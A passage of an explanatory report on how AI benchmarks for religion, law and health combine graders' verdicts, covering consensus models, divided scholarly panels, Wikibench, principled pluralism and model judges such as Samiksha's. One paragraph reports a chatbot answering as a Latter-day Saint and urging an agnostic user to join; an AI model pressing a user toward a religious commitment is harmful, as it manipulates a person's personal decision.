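This model differs from the consensus model mainly in giving each grader a full table of error rates instead of one competence score. A strict examiner might pass 80% of good answers and only 2% of bad ones. A pass from this examiner is strong evidence that an answer is good, because good answers are 40 times as likely as bad ones to pass. A fail is much weaker evidence that an answer is bad, because bad answers are only about five times as likely as good ones to fail. A single competence score would give both verdicts the same weight.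 Law examiners differ in harshness, so separate error rates could be useful in grading legal answers.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared voting rules on 1,500 yes/no items with 12 simulated graders, of whom five were expert, five were mediocre and two were wrong more often than right. The Dawid–Skene method recovered the true answers six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote did. A simpler rule, which raised a grader's weight with every vote that matched the consensus, hardly improved on the majority vote because mediocre graders agreed with the consensus often enough to reach the same maximum weight as the experts. A benchmark whose documentation states only that graders were weighted by reliability may therefore have gained very little from the weighting.

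Every item in the simulation had a true answer, which is the most favourable case for Dawid–Skene. When people disagree about religion or medicine, there may be no shared true answer for the method to recover.

### When there is no shared answer to find

Many people in Latin America classify illnesses and remedies as hot or cold, a distinction that has little to do with temperature. Anthropologists often assumed that members of a community share these classifications. Susan Weller, who co-wrote *Culture as Consensus*, asked people in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 which of 27 diseases were contagious and which needed hot or cold medicine.

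The 24 people agreed closely about which diseases are contagious. All of them said that smallpox is and that diabetes is not. They had no such consensus about medicine. The 23 who answered were not unanimous about any disease. Twelve said that diabetes does not need a cold remedy, and 13 said the same of smallpox.

A majority vote would still have produced 27 answers about hot and cold medicine, and a benchmark could have scored chatbots against them. The consensus model includes a check that prevents this. If everyone draws on one set of answers, a single factor, competence, should explain most of the agreement between them. Each factor has an eigenvalue, calculated from the table of corrected agreement, that measures how much it explains. By a common rule of thumb, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and no grader should have a negative competence.

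For contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. For hot and cold medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values. Romney and colleagues then looked at the other 12 people separately, to check whether the town had two traditions, and found no consensus among them either. They concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs on the subject.

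Healers might have agreed more than their neighbours. Romney and colleagues cite a study by Linda Garro in Mexico, in which curers and older women agreed more about diseases than non-curers and younger women did. So the Guatemalan result is a good reason not to build a key from the townspeople's answers, but a healer in the region might still be able to supply one.

### Two traditions on one panel

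A panel can also fail because its members know two different sets of answers. Suppose three Hanafi and two Shafi'i scholars answer 100 yes/no questions, each following their own school without a mistake. Scholars of the same school always agree, but the two schools disagree on 40 questions, including whether the law prescribes a funeral prayer for someone far away.

A majority vote produces the Hanafi answer on all 40 disputed questions. Against the resulting key, the Hanafis score 100% and the Shafi'is score 60%, as does a model that knows Shafi'i law perfectly. The key's answers to the disputed questions depend only on whom the researchers invited, so if they had invited two Hanafis and three Shafi'is, the scores would be reversed.

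The corrected agreement is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 within a school and 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 between schools. The table of all five scholars has two factors that matter:

| | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three Hanafis | 2 | 1 |
| Each of the two Shafi'is | 1 | −3 |
| **Eigenvalue** | **3.2** | **1.8** |

A reader can check by hand that the first eigenvalue is 3.2. Multiplying a Hanafi's row of agreements by the first factor gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 6.4, which is 3.2 times the Hanafi's value of 2. A Shafi'i's row gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 3.2, which is 3.2 times the Shafi'i's value of 1.

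The ratio of the eigenvalues is 3.2 / 1.8, or about 1.8, which is well below 3, so a single key shouldn't be used. The signs of the second factor show why, because they separate the two schools. A researcher who skipped the check would see only the first factor, in which every value is positive and the Shafi'is appear half as competent as the Hanafis. A weighted vote would then give the Shafi'is less influence than a plain majority vote does. Adding more scholars wouldn't help, because with 30 Hanafis and 20 Shafi'is the eigenvalues are 32 and 18, so the ratio is the same, while the weighted vote assigns more confidence to the Hanafi answers.

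### How the two traditions can slip through

A divided panel can pass the check if the benchmark includes enough questions on which everyone agrees. Suppose the researchers add 100 questions on which all Muslims agree, such as how many times a day to pray. The two schools now agree on 160 of 200 questions, or 80%, and the ratio of the eigenvalues rises to about 4.3. The panel passes, although the key still marks the Shafi'is wrong on the same 40 questions. This problem is especially likely in benchmarks that mix core teachings with disputed ones, so researchers should run the check on each topic separately.

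The check doesn't work with only three graders. Two Hanafis and one Shafi'i with the same agreement rates would have competences of 1, 1 and 0.2. These three numbers fit the three agreement rates exactly, so the fit can't reveal that the model is wrong, and a good Shafi'i scholar would look like someone who guesses most of the time. Four graders form six pairs but have only four unknown competences, so a poor fit can reveal that the model is wrong.

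Graders may also agree too much. In *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026), ten language models answered questions from the World Values Survey as if they were people from each of ten countries. On religious values, the models' consensus matched the human one on 80% to 100% of questions. But the first factor explained about 17 percentage points more of the variation among the models than among the people, so the models' answers made each country look more united than it is. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family and each model answered six times, so some of the extra agreement probably comes from related models and repeated answers. A community that filled its panel with closely related graders could pass the eigenvalue check even if its members didn't share one set of beliefs.

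Pothugunta and Lalor also warn against treating a high competence score as a sign of better cultural knowledge, because the score only measures how closely a person's answers match the majority pattern. A reformer, or the last elder who remembers an older custom, would score badly.

### Several keys, or none

If the researchers know which school each scholar follows, they can give each school its own key. Often they don't know, or the important division isn't the one on the application form. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) uses an extended consensus model that finds the groups from the answers, without the number of groups being set in advance, and estimates a separate key for each. The model also uses a neural network's representation of each question's subject, so that answers about one subject help predict answers about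 similar ones. Gürkan and Suchow tested it on questions such as the risks of different hazards, the healthiness of foods and what makes a good leader.

For the five scholars, a model of this kind should find two keys and rate everyone as fully competent in their own school. But it places each person in exactly one group, and some people draw on both sets of ideas. In Bangladesh, traditional and medically trained birth attendants differ over how much bleeding after a birth is normal and whether spirits can cause it, but a woman may have learned from both her grandmother and a clinic. *When there is more than one answer key*, by Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues, studies beliefs about such bleeding in the Matlab area and measures how much each person draws on each set of ideas. The key a researcher then uses matters a great deal for a chatbot's safety, because a compromise between two views of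 how much bleeding is dangerous could delay a trip to hospital.

A benchmark can also publish the votes without choosing a winner. A single answer key hides the difference between a 9 to 1 split among graders and a 6 to 4 split. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that models such as Dawid–Skene discard this information, while a plain count of votes keeps it. The paper used sentence pairs that had each been labelled by 100 people. About ten labels per pair were enough to train a model to reproduce the overall split fairly well, but ranking the pairs by how contested they were took 20 to 50. Most of the expert panels in religion, law and medicine have two to five graders, so they can report that a question is disputed but can't say much about how disputed it is.

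Before choosing any of these methods, researchers should find out why the graders disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes disagreement that comes from the question from disagreement that comes from the grader. In its case study, which also concerned sentence pairs, stable differences between graders mattered more than hard questions. A vote is reasonable if all the graders have trouble with the same questions, since the wording may be at fault. But if the same people always take the same side, as the five scholars do, a single key will misrepresent some of them.

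### The doctrinal paradox

Even graders who share a tradition can vote their way to a result that they reject. Take the boy who kicked a football through his neighbour's window. He must pay if he was careless and if his kick broke the window. Three judges hear the case:

| | Was he careless? | Did his kick break the window? | Must he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
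| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the judges vote on the result, the boy wins by two votes to one. If they vote on each question and then apply the rule, he loses, because a majority finds him careless and a majority finds that he broke the window. This is called the doctrinal paradox, and it arises even though none of the judges has made an error of logic. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that any rule that treats the judges alike, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, will sometimes produce inconsistent results.

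A rubric turns one verdict into many small ones, so it is open to the same problem. Suppose three scholars grade a chatbot's advice to a diabetic woman about Ramadan. The advice passes only if it meets all three criteria:

| | States the ruling correctly | Cites only sound sayings of the Prophet | Gives an adequate medical warning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Fail |
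| Scholar 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Fail |
| Scholar 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Fail |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Fail** |

The advice meets every criterion by two votes to one, so a benchmark that combines the scholars' votes criterion by criterion would pass it, even though all three scholars would fail it. Benchmarks with long rubrics that require an answer to meet every criterion, such as Harvey's legal benchmark, would run the greatest risk of this if several graders voted on each criterion.

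Averaging points avoids the contradiction. If each criterion is worth one point, every scholar gives the advice two out of three, and the average is 67% whether the points are added by scholar or by criterion. Taking the majority grade on each criterion would give 100%. Researchers who use several graders should average the points, or also collect an overall verdict from each grader and read the answers where the combined verdict differs from the criterion-by-criterion result.

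An average also doesn't show whether the scholars agreed. A score of 67% could mean that all three found the same serious fault, which a developer should fix at once. It could also mean, as here, that each found a different fault and the other two disagreed, in which case the right response is to ask the scholars for their reasons.

### Can a tradition be averaged?

Some scholars reject the idea behind all these methods, that a tradition consists of answers an outsider can collect and combine. Fauria (2026), in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, reports two forms of this objection. Both concern how companies shape their models, but they also apply to answer keys, because developers train models to do well on benchmarks.

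Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to treating religion as a rule book. He argues that people live their religion in "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways, and that a developer who expects every faith to supply a set of moral principles will favour some faiths and distort others. The rule-book view comes from scriptural religions, chiefly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and fits much less well where people do not see their religion mainly as a system of ethics.

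Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's independent Oversight Board, says a living tradition can learn from others, but does so organically and over time. He worries that AI tends to throw everything together and so "makes sense of none of it". The approach he criticizes resembles one that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described in 2025, when he said ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view.

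Using separate answer keys resolves much of Carozza's objection. A benchmark that marks Hanafi answers against Hanafi law and Catholic answers against Catholic teaching doesn't blend traditions, and researchers can use the eigenvalue check to see when they are about to do so. But his objection holds against a single key for all believers. On the 40 questions that divided the five scholars, an average of their answers would represent neither school, and no believer would have reason to follow it.

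Keane's objection is harder to answer, but it has least force where a tradition has written rules that people are expected to follow. A jurist who gives a definite answer about what a fasting woman must do isn't distorting Islam, just as a lawyer who states a filing deadline isn't distorting the law. Romney and colleagues also claim less than Keane's criticism might suggest, since they set out to measure only the part of a culture that its members carry in their heads, and they say that the model does not suit personal preferences.

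An answer key needs questions that have answers, and some traditions supply far more of them than others. An encyclopedia of fiqh yields hundreds. A community that passes on its religion mainly through ritual, song and family duties may yield a few dozen, and those may miss what its members care about most. Giving every tradition the same total weight would correct for the unequal numbers but would not improve the questions.

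Separate keys also require someone to draw boundaries between traditions. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religious studies whom Fauria also interviewed, says that the people who practised what we now call Hinduism and Buddhism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. A statistical model can find groups of people who answer alike, which is better than starting from a list of world religions, but it can't show whether the people in a group see themselves as one or who has the standing to speak for them.

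The methods also miss judgment that depends on the person asking, which matters for rabbis as much as for muftis. Two rabbis might each tell one mourner to keep a custom strictly but let another, who is close to collapse, set it aside. If they were asked on a questionnaire only whether a mourner must keep the custom, one rabbi could answer yes and the other no. A consensus model would then lower both their scores, even though a short conversation might show that they agree.

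## How panels settle disagreements

If two rabbis give different answers to a questionnaire about whether a mourner must keep a custom, there are at least four possible reasons. One rabbi may have ticked the wrong box. The question may be unclear, so one answered for the usual case and the other for every case. One may know that the mourner is close to collapse, and the other may not. Or they may read the question the same way and know the same facts but disagree about the law.

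A vote produces an answer without revealing the reason for the disagreement, yet each reason calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | How a panel can recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The grader withdraws the verdict on seeing it again | Correct the verdict |
| An unclear question | Graders explain the same word differently | Rewrite the question or definition and grade again |
| Missing context | A grader changes the verdict on learning a fact | Add the fact to the question |
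| A real division | Graders understand each other's reasons and keep their verdicts | Record both answers |

A panel should rule out the first three causes before it concludes that a tradition is divided. Otherwise it may record a slip as a second opinion, and a model could be given credit for an answer that no rabbi holds. The opposite mistake is also serious, because a panel that treats a real division as carelessness may keep asking the minority to check their work until they give in.

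### Wikipedia editors label a test

All four causes appear in *Wikibench*, a study of Wikipedia by Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024). Wikipedia's editors work from written rules and have long practice in arguing about them. They also use AI models, much simpler than chatbots, to flag edits that damage articles. To train and test these models, volunteers used to label edits on a separate website, Wikilabels, where a single person judged each edit.

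Kuo and colleagues interviewed eight Wikipedians and then built Wikibench into the pages where editors already check changes. Each editor records whether an edit damages the article and whether its author acted in good faith, and can mark the verdict as low-confidence. The group also sets a shared "primary" label, which starts as the first editor's verdict. Any participant can change it, and everyone's individual verdicts stay visible beside it.

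Twelve editors from nine countries used the system for a week and collected 757 edits. One editor described correcting shared labels that looked like mistakes, but waiting for consensus if another editor had deliberately chosen the label.

Editors argued early on about an edit that added links to a passage already full of them. Some thought the clutter harmed the article and others thought it harmless. They disagreed because the definition of "damaging" was unclear. When they realised they had no common definition, they replaced the researchers' one-line version. Under the new definition, editors compare the article before and after the edit, and an edit that makes it neither better nor worse is not damaging.

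In another case, an editor in Italy saw nothing wrong with a picture added to an article about a Southeast Asian coffee. An editor in Singapore explained in a note that the picture showed a company logo and violated copyright, and the first editor agreed that the edit was damaging. But the editors stayed divided over an edit that split a link in two. Some objected that it broke the style guide, while others replied that it made the text easier to read and that the guide was not strictly mandatory.

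Kuo and colleagues use confidence to help sort these cases. If editors disagree and many are unsure, the edit is probably ambiguous, but if they disagree confidently, they more likely have different views. Confidence is a useful but limited clue because a grader who lacks a fact can be confidently wrong, as in the case of the coffee picture.

To check Wikibench's shared labels, the researchers compared them with existing Wikilabels labels for 90 edits. The two systems disagreed on 33. Five other editors then discussed these without seeing either set of labels, and their conclusions mostly matched Wikibench's. The five had volunteered for the main study but were unavailable that week, so they may share its participants' outlook.

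The participants also wrote a statement asking Wikipedians not to use the labels on the site outside the research project without a strong consensus. In it, they warned that the edits were not a representative sample.

### Discussion, rulings and anonymous rounds

In Wikibench, graders each give a verdict, then discuss their verdicts and reasons until they can accept one answer. Discussion is the best way to find unclear wording and missing facts, but graders stop being independent once they start talking. One Wikibench participant worried that "small guys" would follow the "big guys" when everyone could see who had said what. A seminary student grading beside a former teacher would feel this pressure much more strongly. Starting from the first verdict may also favour whoever answers first. Graders can protect some independence by recording their verdicts before they see anyone else's, and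 the panel should keep those records even if it later agrees.

Adjudication is faster. Two people grade separately, and a senior grader rules where they differ. Suppose each of the two is right on 90% of yes/no questions and they make mistakes independently. They will disagree on 18% of the questions and agree on a wrong answer for only 1%. If the senior grader is right 95% of the time, about 98% of the final answers will be correct. That is more accurate than the senior grader would be alone, and the senior grader reviews only the 18% of questions in dispute.

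This calculation works when a disagreement comes from a grader's slip. If the graders disagree because they follow different schools, the senior grader may decide every contested question in favor of their own school. An adjudicator therefore needs the power to rule that both answers are correct, as in a key with separate answers for each school, or to send a question back for rewriting. It also helps if the adjudicator gives written reasons. The Thai bar examiners who disagreed about a missing citation, for example, could have applied one written ruling to every similar answer.

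The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the exchange of reasons but hides who gave them. It works in rounds:

1. Each grader sends a coordinator a mark and a reason.
2. The coordinator sends everyone the marks and reasons without names.
3. The graders mark again, and may keep their first mark.
4. The panel stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the marks stop changing.

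Suppose five scholars give a chatbot's answer about fasting marks of 3, 7, 8, 8 and 9 out of 10. The scholar who gave 3 explains that the answer cites a saying of the Prophet that does not exist. The others check, and the second-round marks are 3, 3, 3, 4 and 8. The median, or middle mark, falls from 8 to 3 because one scholar caught an error the others had missed. If the panel had voted after the first round, the other four would have outvoted that scholar.

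People also move towards the median simply because others are near it, so convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy. In an early RAND experiment, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest at first and about twice the lowest by the end, but nobody could check whether the final estimates were accurate.

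Anonymity has a drawback in communities where a judgment's weight depends on who gives it. An elder may reasonably refuse to let a ruling circulate without a name, and in a small community the others may recognise the elder's reasoning anyway.

### The cost of dropping disputed questions

Benchmark developers can avoid all this work by deleting any question on which the graders disagree, but this can change which model ranks first. If graders agree on 80 questions and are divided on another 20, for which a good answer would explain both views, a model that leads because it explains both views well could lose first place when those 20 are deleted.

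| | Agreed questions (80) | Disputed questions (20) | Score on all 100 | Score after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76 correct | 4 correct | 80% | 95% |
| Model B | 72 correct | 12 correct | 84% | 90% |

Model B scores higher than Model A on the full test, but lower once the disputed questions are removed. Removing them also raises both models' scores, which makes the models look more reliable than they are.

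Disagreement is more common on some topics than on others. Muslim jurists, for example, disagree much more about divorce than about the number of daily prayers. A developer who deletes disputed questions therefore leaves the test with fewer of the questions on which people most need careful advice.

A threshold for agreement can also keep a minority's position out of the answer key, whatever the minority's size. For example, a panel of ten jurists might keep a question only if at least eight agree on the answer. If nine are Hanafi and one is Maliki, the panel keeps every question that divides the schools, with the Hanafi answer. If six are Hanafi and four are Maliki, it drops those questions.

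Removing an item is sometimes justified. Midway through the Wikibench study, participants found that administrators had hidden some of the labelled edits from public view. The participants removed these edits from the dataset so that everyone could inspect all of it. But administrators hide edits mainly because they contain serious abuse, private information or copyright violations, so the dataset probably underrepresents some of the worst edits. Developers who remove questions should at least publish how many they removed and on what subjects. If they can keep the questions privately, they can report each model's score on them.

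### Publishing every verdict

A benchmark can instead keep the disputed questions and publish how the panel's verdicts were split. This preserves minority views, but the benchmark's developers must still decide how to score each answer. If they score answers by their share of the votes, an answer from seven of ten rabbis gets 0.7 points and the other three rabbis' answer gets 0.3. A model then scores highest by always giving the majority view, even to a user who follows the minority. If the researchers know which group each rabbi belongs to, they can score the model separately for each group and see which groups it serves badly.

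Publishing individual verdicts can also reveal who gave them. In a village with three midwives, everyone may know which one is "midwife 2", and she might not want her patients to read that the other two rejected her advice. The panel should therefore agree on what it will publish before grading begins.

### Letting each tradition answer

Michael Graham, who leads the Gospel Coalition's benchmark, wants models to stop ruling on disputes between religions. He proposes principled pluralism, in which models present each tradition's beliefs accurately, at length and in its own terms. His manifesto for the organisation applies this to the question "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" The model would first explain that it is answering from the perspective of the historic Christian faith. It would then give several hundred words of Christian arguments for the resurrection and replies to sceptics, and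 finish by offering the view of another religion or a sceptic.

Graham rejects two alternatives. If a model judges religious claims true or false, Christians may like its verdict on the resurrection but not on Muhammad or Joseph Smith, who founded the Latter-day Saint movement. If it summarises every religion, none gets enough space. According to Wadsworth, Graham said at the July webinar that each tradition usually gets 75 to 125 words and that his approach would give smaller traditions room to explain themselves.

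The proposal helps a grading panel because Christian and Muslim scholars don't have to agree about the resurrection. Each group only has to judge whether a model states its own teaching correctly. The main drawback is for users who want to know what historians think. They would first read several hundred words of argument for one side, which includes sceptics' points only so that Christians can answer them.

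Graham limits the format to a tradition's agreed core teachings. In Fide AI's tests of Christian guidance, asking models to compare perspectives helped on secondary doctrines but could do harm on core ones, which lends this limit some support. Graham and Noble call principled pluralism the simplest and most effective way to quickly improve secular models' theology and ethics scores. They may be right, but a higher score on a benchmark from the organisation that proposed the format is not independent evidence that it serves users better.

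It is also unclear whose agreement counts. The Gospel Coalition asks for answers that reflect "the consensus of its adherents", but it reserves scores of 80 and above for answers that fit historic Protestant teaching, even though about half of the world's Christians are Catholic.

The format offers less help when someone wants advice. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) compares two models' replies to an agnostic who was thinking of joining the Latter-day Saints. DeepSeek v3.1 answered as if it were a member, using "we believe", and suggested that the Holy Spirit was inviting the user to learn more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that leaving has serious social consequences and recommended talking to former members. DeepSeek's reply presents the tradition in its own terms but also urges the user to join. Someone making this decision might need Claude's warnings, though a church member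 could find them one-sided. Describing the church's teaching accurately would not settle how much encouragement or warning to give.

### Are Latter-day Saints Christians?

Principled pluralism is hardest to apply when people disagree about who belongs to a tradition. In June 2026, the US Department of Defense shortened the list of religions that troops can choose from and did not label the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints as Christian. ABC News' *A Pentagon list overhaul puts Mormon church’s Christian identity back in the spotlight* (2026) reports that Senator John Curtis of Utah, a church member, called it unacceptable for the government to describe a faith in a way that contradicts its own self-description.

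The church calls itself Christian but neither Catholic nor Protestant, and teaches that salvation comes only through faith in Jesus Christ. Many other clergy and scholars dispute that it is Christian because it has an additional scripture, rejects the Nicene Creed, and regards the Father, Son and Holy Spirit as distinct beings. The Catholic Church does not recognise its baptisms as Christian.

The department responded by removing the Christian label from 20 other traditions, including the Catholic and Lutheran ones, much as a benchmark's designers might drop a disputed question. The list now treats the Latter-day Saints the same way as those churches, but a chaplain can't learn from it that Catholics are Christians.

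Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Latter-day Saints are Christians. Under Graham's format, the model must first select which tradition's perspective to answer from. An answer from the perspective of the "historic Christian faith" will usually be no, while an answer from the church's own perspective will be yes. Both can accurately describe what a tradition teaches. For disputed questions, Graham's alternative is to summarise the views within a tradition. That doesn't solve the problem, because treating this as a dispute within Christianity already counts Latter-day Saints as Christians.

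Panellists who disagree about whether Latter-day Saints are Christian can still agree on what a fair answer contains. A rubric could give credit for explaining that the Latter-day Saint church centres its worship on Jesus and rejects the Nicene account of the Trinity, for stating what each side means by "Christian", and for attributing each conclusion to the people who hold it. A Latter-day Saint and a Baptist could both grade such an answer as accurate without agreeing on the conclusion.

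### Who sits on the panel

The membership dispute also shows how much a panel's disagreements depend on who is invited. A panel of Baptists and Catholics might find no disagreement to settle, because the people who would object are absent. Researchers who invite only office-holders can miss the views of a community's other members in the same way.

The Catholic Church ordains only men, so a panel of priests will have no women on it, even for questions about pregnancy or an abusive husband. A community can add women to a panel without changing its rules on ordination. Some Orthodox Jewish communities, for instance, have *yoatzot halacha*, women trained to advise other women on the religious laws of marriage and menstruation. They take difficult questions to a rabbi. A Catholic panel could include nuns and lay theologians.

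The Gospel Coalition's founding documents reserve church leadership for qualified men, but two of its seven graders are women. The graders vary much less in education. Six of their biographies list a doctorate, and the seventh grader is a seminary professor. Such a panel is well qualified to spot a mistake about the Trinity, but an ordinary churchgoer may be better at noticing that an answer is confusing or would hurt someone who had just lost a child.

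Dissenters and former members are harder to select. A council of elders is unlikely to nominate its critics, and outside researchers may prefer critics who share their own views. The community's institutions could fill some panel seats and an open call the rest. It helps to ask current members mainly about the teaching and former members mainly about the consequences of leaving.

One seat may give a minority little influence, since a single woman on a panel of nine can lose every vote. She needs a way to make her objection count, such as the right to send a question back for discussion or to publish her verdict separately.

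It also matters who supplies the questions. In the AllFaith benchmark, 109 of the 150 questions come from real chatbot conversations. Wingate and colleagues attribute 26 of the other 41 to Latter-day Saint sources, 7 to Protestant, 5 to Jewish and 3 to Catholic, with none from Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist contributors. The imbalance probably had little effect on the headline score, because Latter-day Saint questions made up about 17% of both the original pool and the final set, so they were about as likely as other questions to reveal a wide gap. But questions from Muslim or Hindu contributors might have revealed omissions that nobody else thought to look for.

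### When different judges give a different result

Wikibench is the clearest documented case of a community's judgments reversing a ranking of AI models. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had developed Revert-Risk to replace an older model, ORES. Revert-Risk's developers tested how well each model predicted which edits other users had reversed, and reported that Revert-Risk did better in almost all scenarios. When Kuo and colleagues tested the two models against the twelve editors' labels, ORES did better.

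ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79 on AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen damaging edit as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one. Revert-Risk probably scored lower because people reverse edits for many reasons besides damage. In one case, a vandal kept reversing an edit that repaired vandalism. Revert-Risk flagged the repair as damaging, while ORES and the editors rated it harmless.

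However, ORES may have had an advantage because its developers had trained it on Wikipedians' explicit verdicts about damage, the same kind of verdict that the test used. Some of the 90 edits from Wikilabels may also have been in its training data. The comparison also changed the standard as well as the judges, replacing a record of what users had done with editors' views of what they should do.

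Other studies changed the judges more directly. In 1995, Ian Coulter, Alan Adams and Paul Shekelle compared two panels that had rated when spinal manipulation is appropriate for low back pain. The all-chiropractor panel judged it appropriate in more situations than the panel drawn from several professions. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues let practitioners choose the mix of people whose views should count in classifying online comments, and used a model to predict how those people would vote. The chosen juries changed 14% of the classifications.

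A similar test would be easy to run on religious benchmarks. The Gospel Coalition could ask seven Catholic scholars to write their own rubrics and regrade the answers from its small first benchmark. If DeepSeek still came first and Llama last, the ranking would depend much less on the original panel's Protestant standard than readers would expect from the wording of its scale.

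## Language models grading in the community's place

The Gospel Coalition's first benchmark put only seven questions to seven platforms, so seven Catholic scholars could regrade it in a few days. The second edition covers 46 models, and its hundred ethics scenarios alone would give the scholars at least 4,600 answers to read.

Larger benchmarks quickly become unmanageable for human graders. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, like the legal part of PRBench, and ten models answer each question three times because their answers vary from run to run. That makes 15,000 answers. The lawyers whom Yang and colleagues studied took a median of 4.7 minutes to score an answer with a rubric. At that pace, one grader would need 1,175 hours, and two independent graders would need a total of 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Each new model would add 1,500 answers and 235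 hours of grading across both graders.

A large paid workforce can handle such numbers. Karya's *LLM Evaluation for Microsoft* reports 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in three weeks. Karya is an Indian organisation that pays people across the country for data work. Nobody can recruit more muftis at short notice the way Karya can recruit more data workers, so many benchmarks, including AllFaith, use a model judge.

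### From a rubric to a model's grade

A model judge works from a written prompt that contains the question, the answer and the rubric. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues publish the prompts for their evaluation of chatbots in India. The trust prompt tells the judge to act as a cautious user and choose one of three options: trust the answer completely (3 points), trust it only after checking (2 points), or want an expert to check it (1 point). Local and cultural understanding also has three levels. For content and for language, the judge ticks problems on a list, such as "bad choice of words". An answer gets 3 points if it has no problems, 2 if it has one, and 1 if it has two or more.

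The final score is the average of the four measures. An answer with one content problem, no language problems, trust only after checking, and a partial grasp of the local context would get (2 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.25.

Researchers then compare a sample of the judge's grades with people's. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of how models respond to harmful and harmless requests in Indian languages, ran its judge twice on 500 responses and got identical labels. For each language, a native speaker also reviewed 320 of the judge's labels. Measuring agreement separately for each language showed that it was almost perfect except in Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68 labels, about a fifth. In all 68, the judge had labelled the reply a refusal and the reviewer considered it compliance.

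Even this careful check has weaknesses. The reviewers saw the judge's label before deciding, which makes it easier to agree with the judge. The 320 labels also came from only 16 prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 320 unrelated labels would be.

### Samiksha's health pilot

Samiksha began with a health pilot in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam between June and August 2025. Karya ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research India. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* describes interviews with five civil-society organisations, four of which already had chatbots. The organisations explained what people ask and what makes an answer good. One said that a chatbot should not simply tell a woman to avoid her family if they oppose her taking up new training. The organisations sometimes disagreed. One accepted a reassuring but slightly misleading answer if it also directed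 the user to a clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

The researchers turned the interviews into a list of topics and four grading criteria. Fifteen paid workers aged 19 to 36 then wrote 810 questions, such as whether papaya leaves help against dengue. They also adapted 780 questions from a chatbot's logs. The instructions influenced what the workers wrote; several asked about rat bites after reading a sample question about snake bites.

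Twenty-three workers, including 12 who had written questions, graded answers from Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.1 405B and the Indian model Sarvam-M. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M also graded the answers. These model judges gave most answers nearly full marks, while the workers took off points for missing information and subtle factual errors. The model judges' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the workers' scores. On average scores, though, the model judges and the workers ranked the three models in broadly the same order, with Qwen3 first and Llama last. This suggests that model judges can rank clearly different models but are poor at predicting what people think of a particular answer.

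### Eleven languages and a disputed ranking

The full version of Samiksha covers health, law, education and finance in 11 languages, including Indian English. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 14 organisations, and native speakers wrote 23,785 questions. Seventeen models answered them, producing about 400,000 answers. Workers scored about 32,000 samples from 14 of the models and compared answers in pairs. Four models that anyone can download and run served as judges: Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and Sarvam-M.

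| Task | Workers' ranking | Judges' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer, from 1 to 3 | Qwen3 235B first (2.68), GPT-5 last (2.43) | GPT-5 first (2.78), Qwen3 235B second (2.77) |
| Choose the better of two answers | Gemma 3 27B first, GPT-5 second | GPT-5 first, Kimi K2 second |

Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are, was 0.27 between workers and judges. If there were no ties, they ordered about 64% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

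Bhat and colleagues call the disagreement the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that the judges reward patterns in GPT-5's writing that people don't like. That explains only part of it, because the workers ranked GPT-5 last when they scored single answers but second when they compared answers. Workers scoring single answers used a rubric that counts faults, and GPT-5's replies were often long and full of jargon, which gave them more faults to mark. A worker comparing two answers might forgive the jargon in the more useful one. The community has to decide which of these two rankings represents its view before anyone can say that a judge fails to match it.

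The judges' scores for local knowledge are more worrying. When workers graded, the models differed most on local and cultural understanding, yet the judges gave this measure their highest average score, 2.72 out of 3. Bhat and colleagues had not expected the judges to assess it meaningfully, since the prompt contained no information about the user's setting. In one case, a model answered a Bengali question about paying an electricity bill by recommending payment apps from Bangladesh, a mistake that a worker in Kolkata would notice at once.

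The workers' grades have limits too. In the pilot, people without medical training found it hard to judge facts, so workers in the full version said whether they would trust an answer instead. GPT-5's health advice may therefore be more accurate than its last place suggests.

The team added human-graded answers as examples to the prompts for Sarvam-M and Qwen3, but only Sarvam-M improved considerably. Its tau with the workers rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in its ranking. Two workers had fully agreed on the grades for every example, so the examples probably did little to improve how Sarvam-M graded contested answers.

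### How experts checked Samiksha

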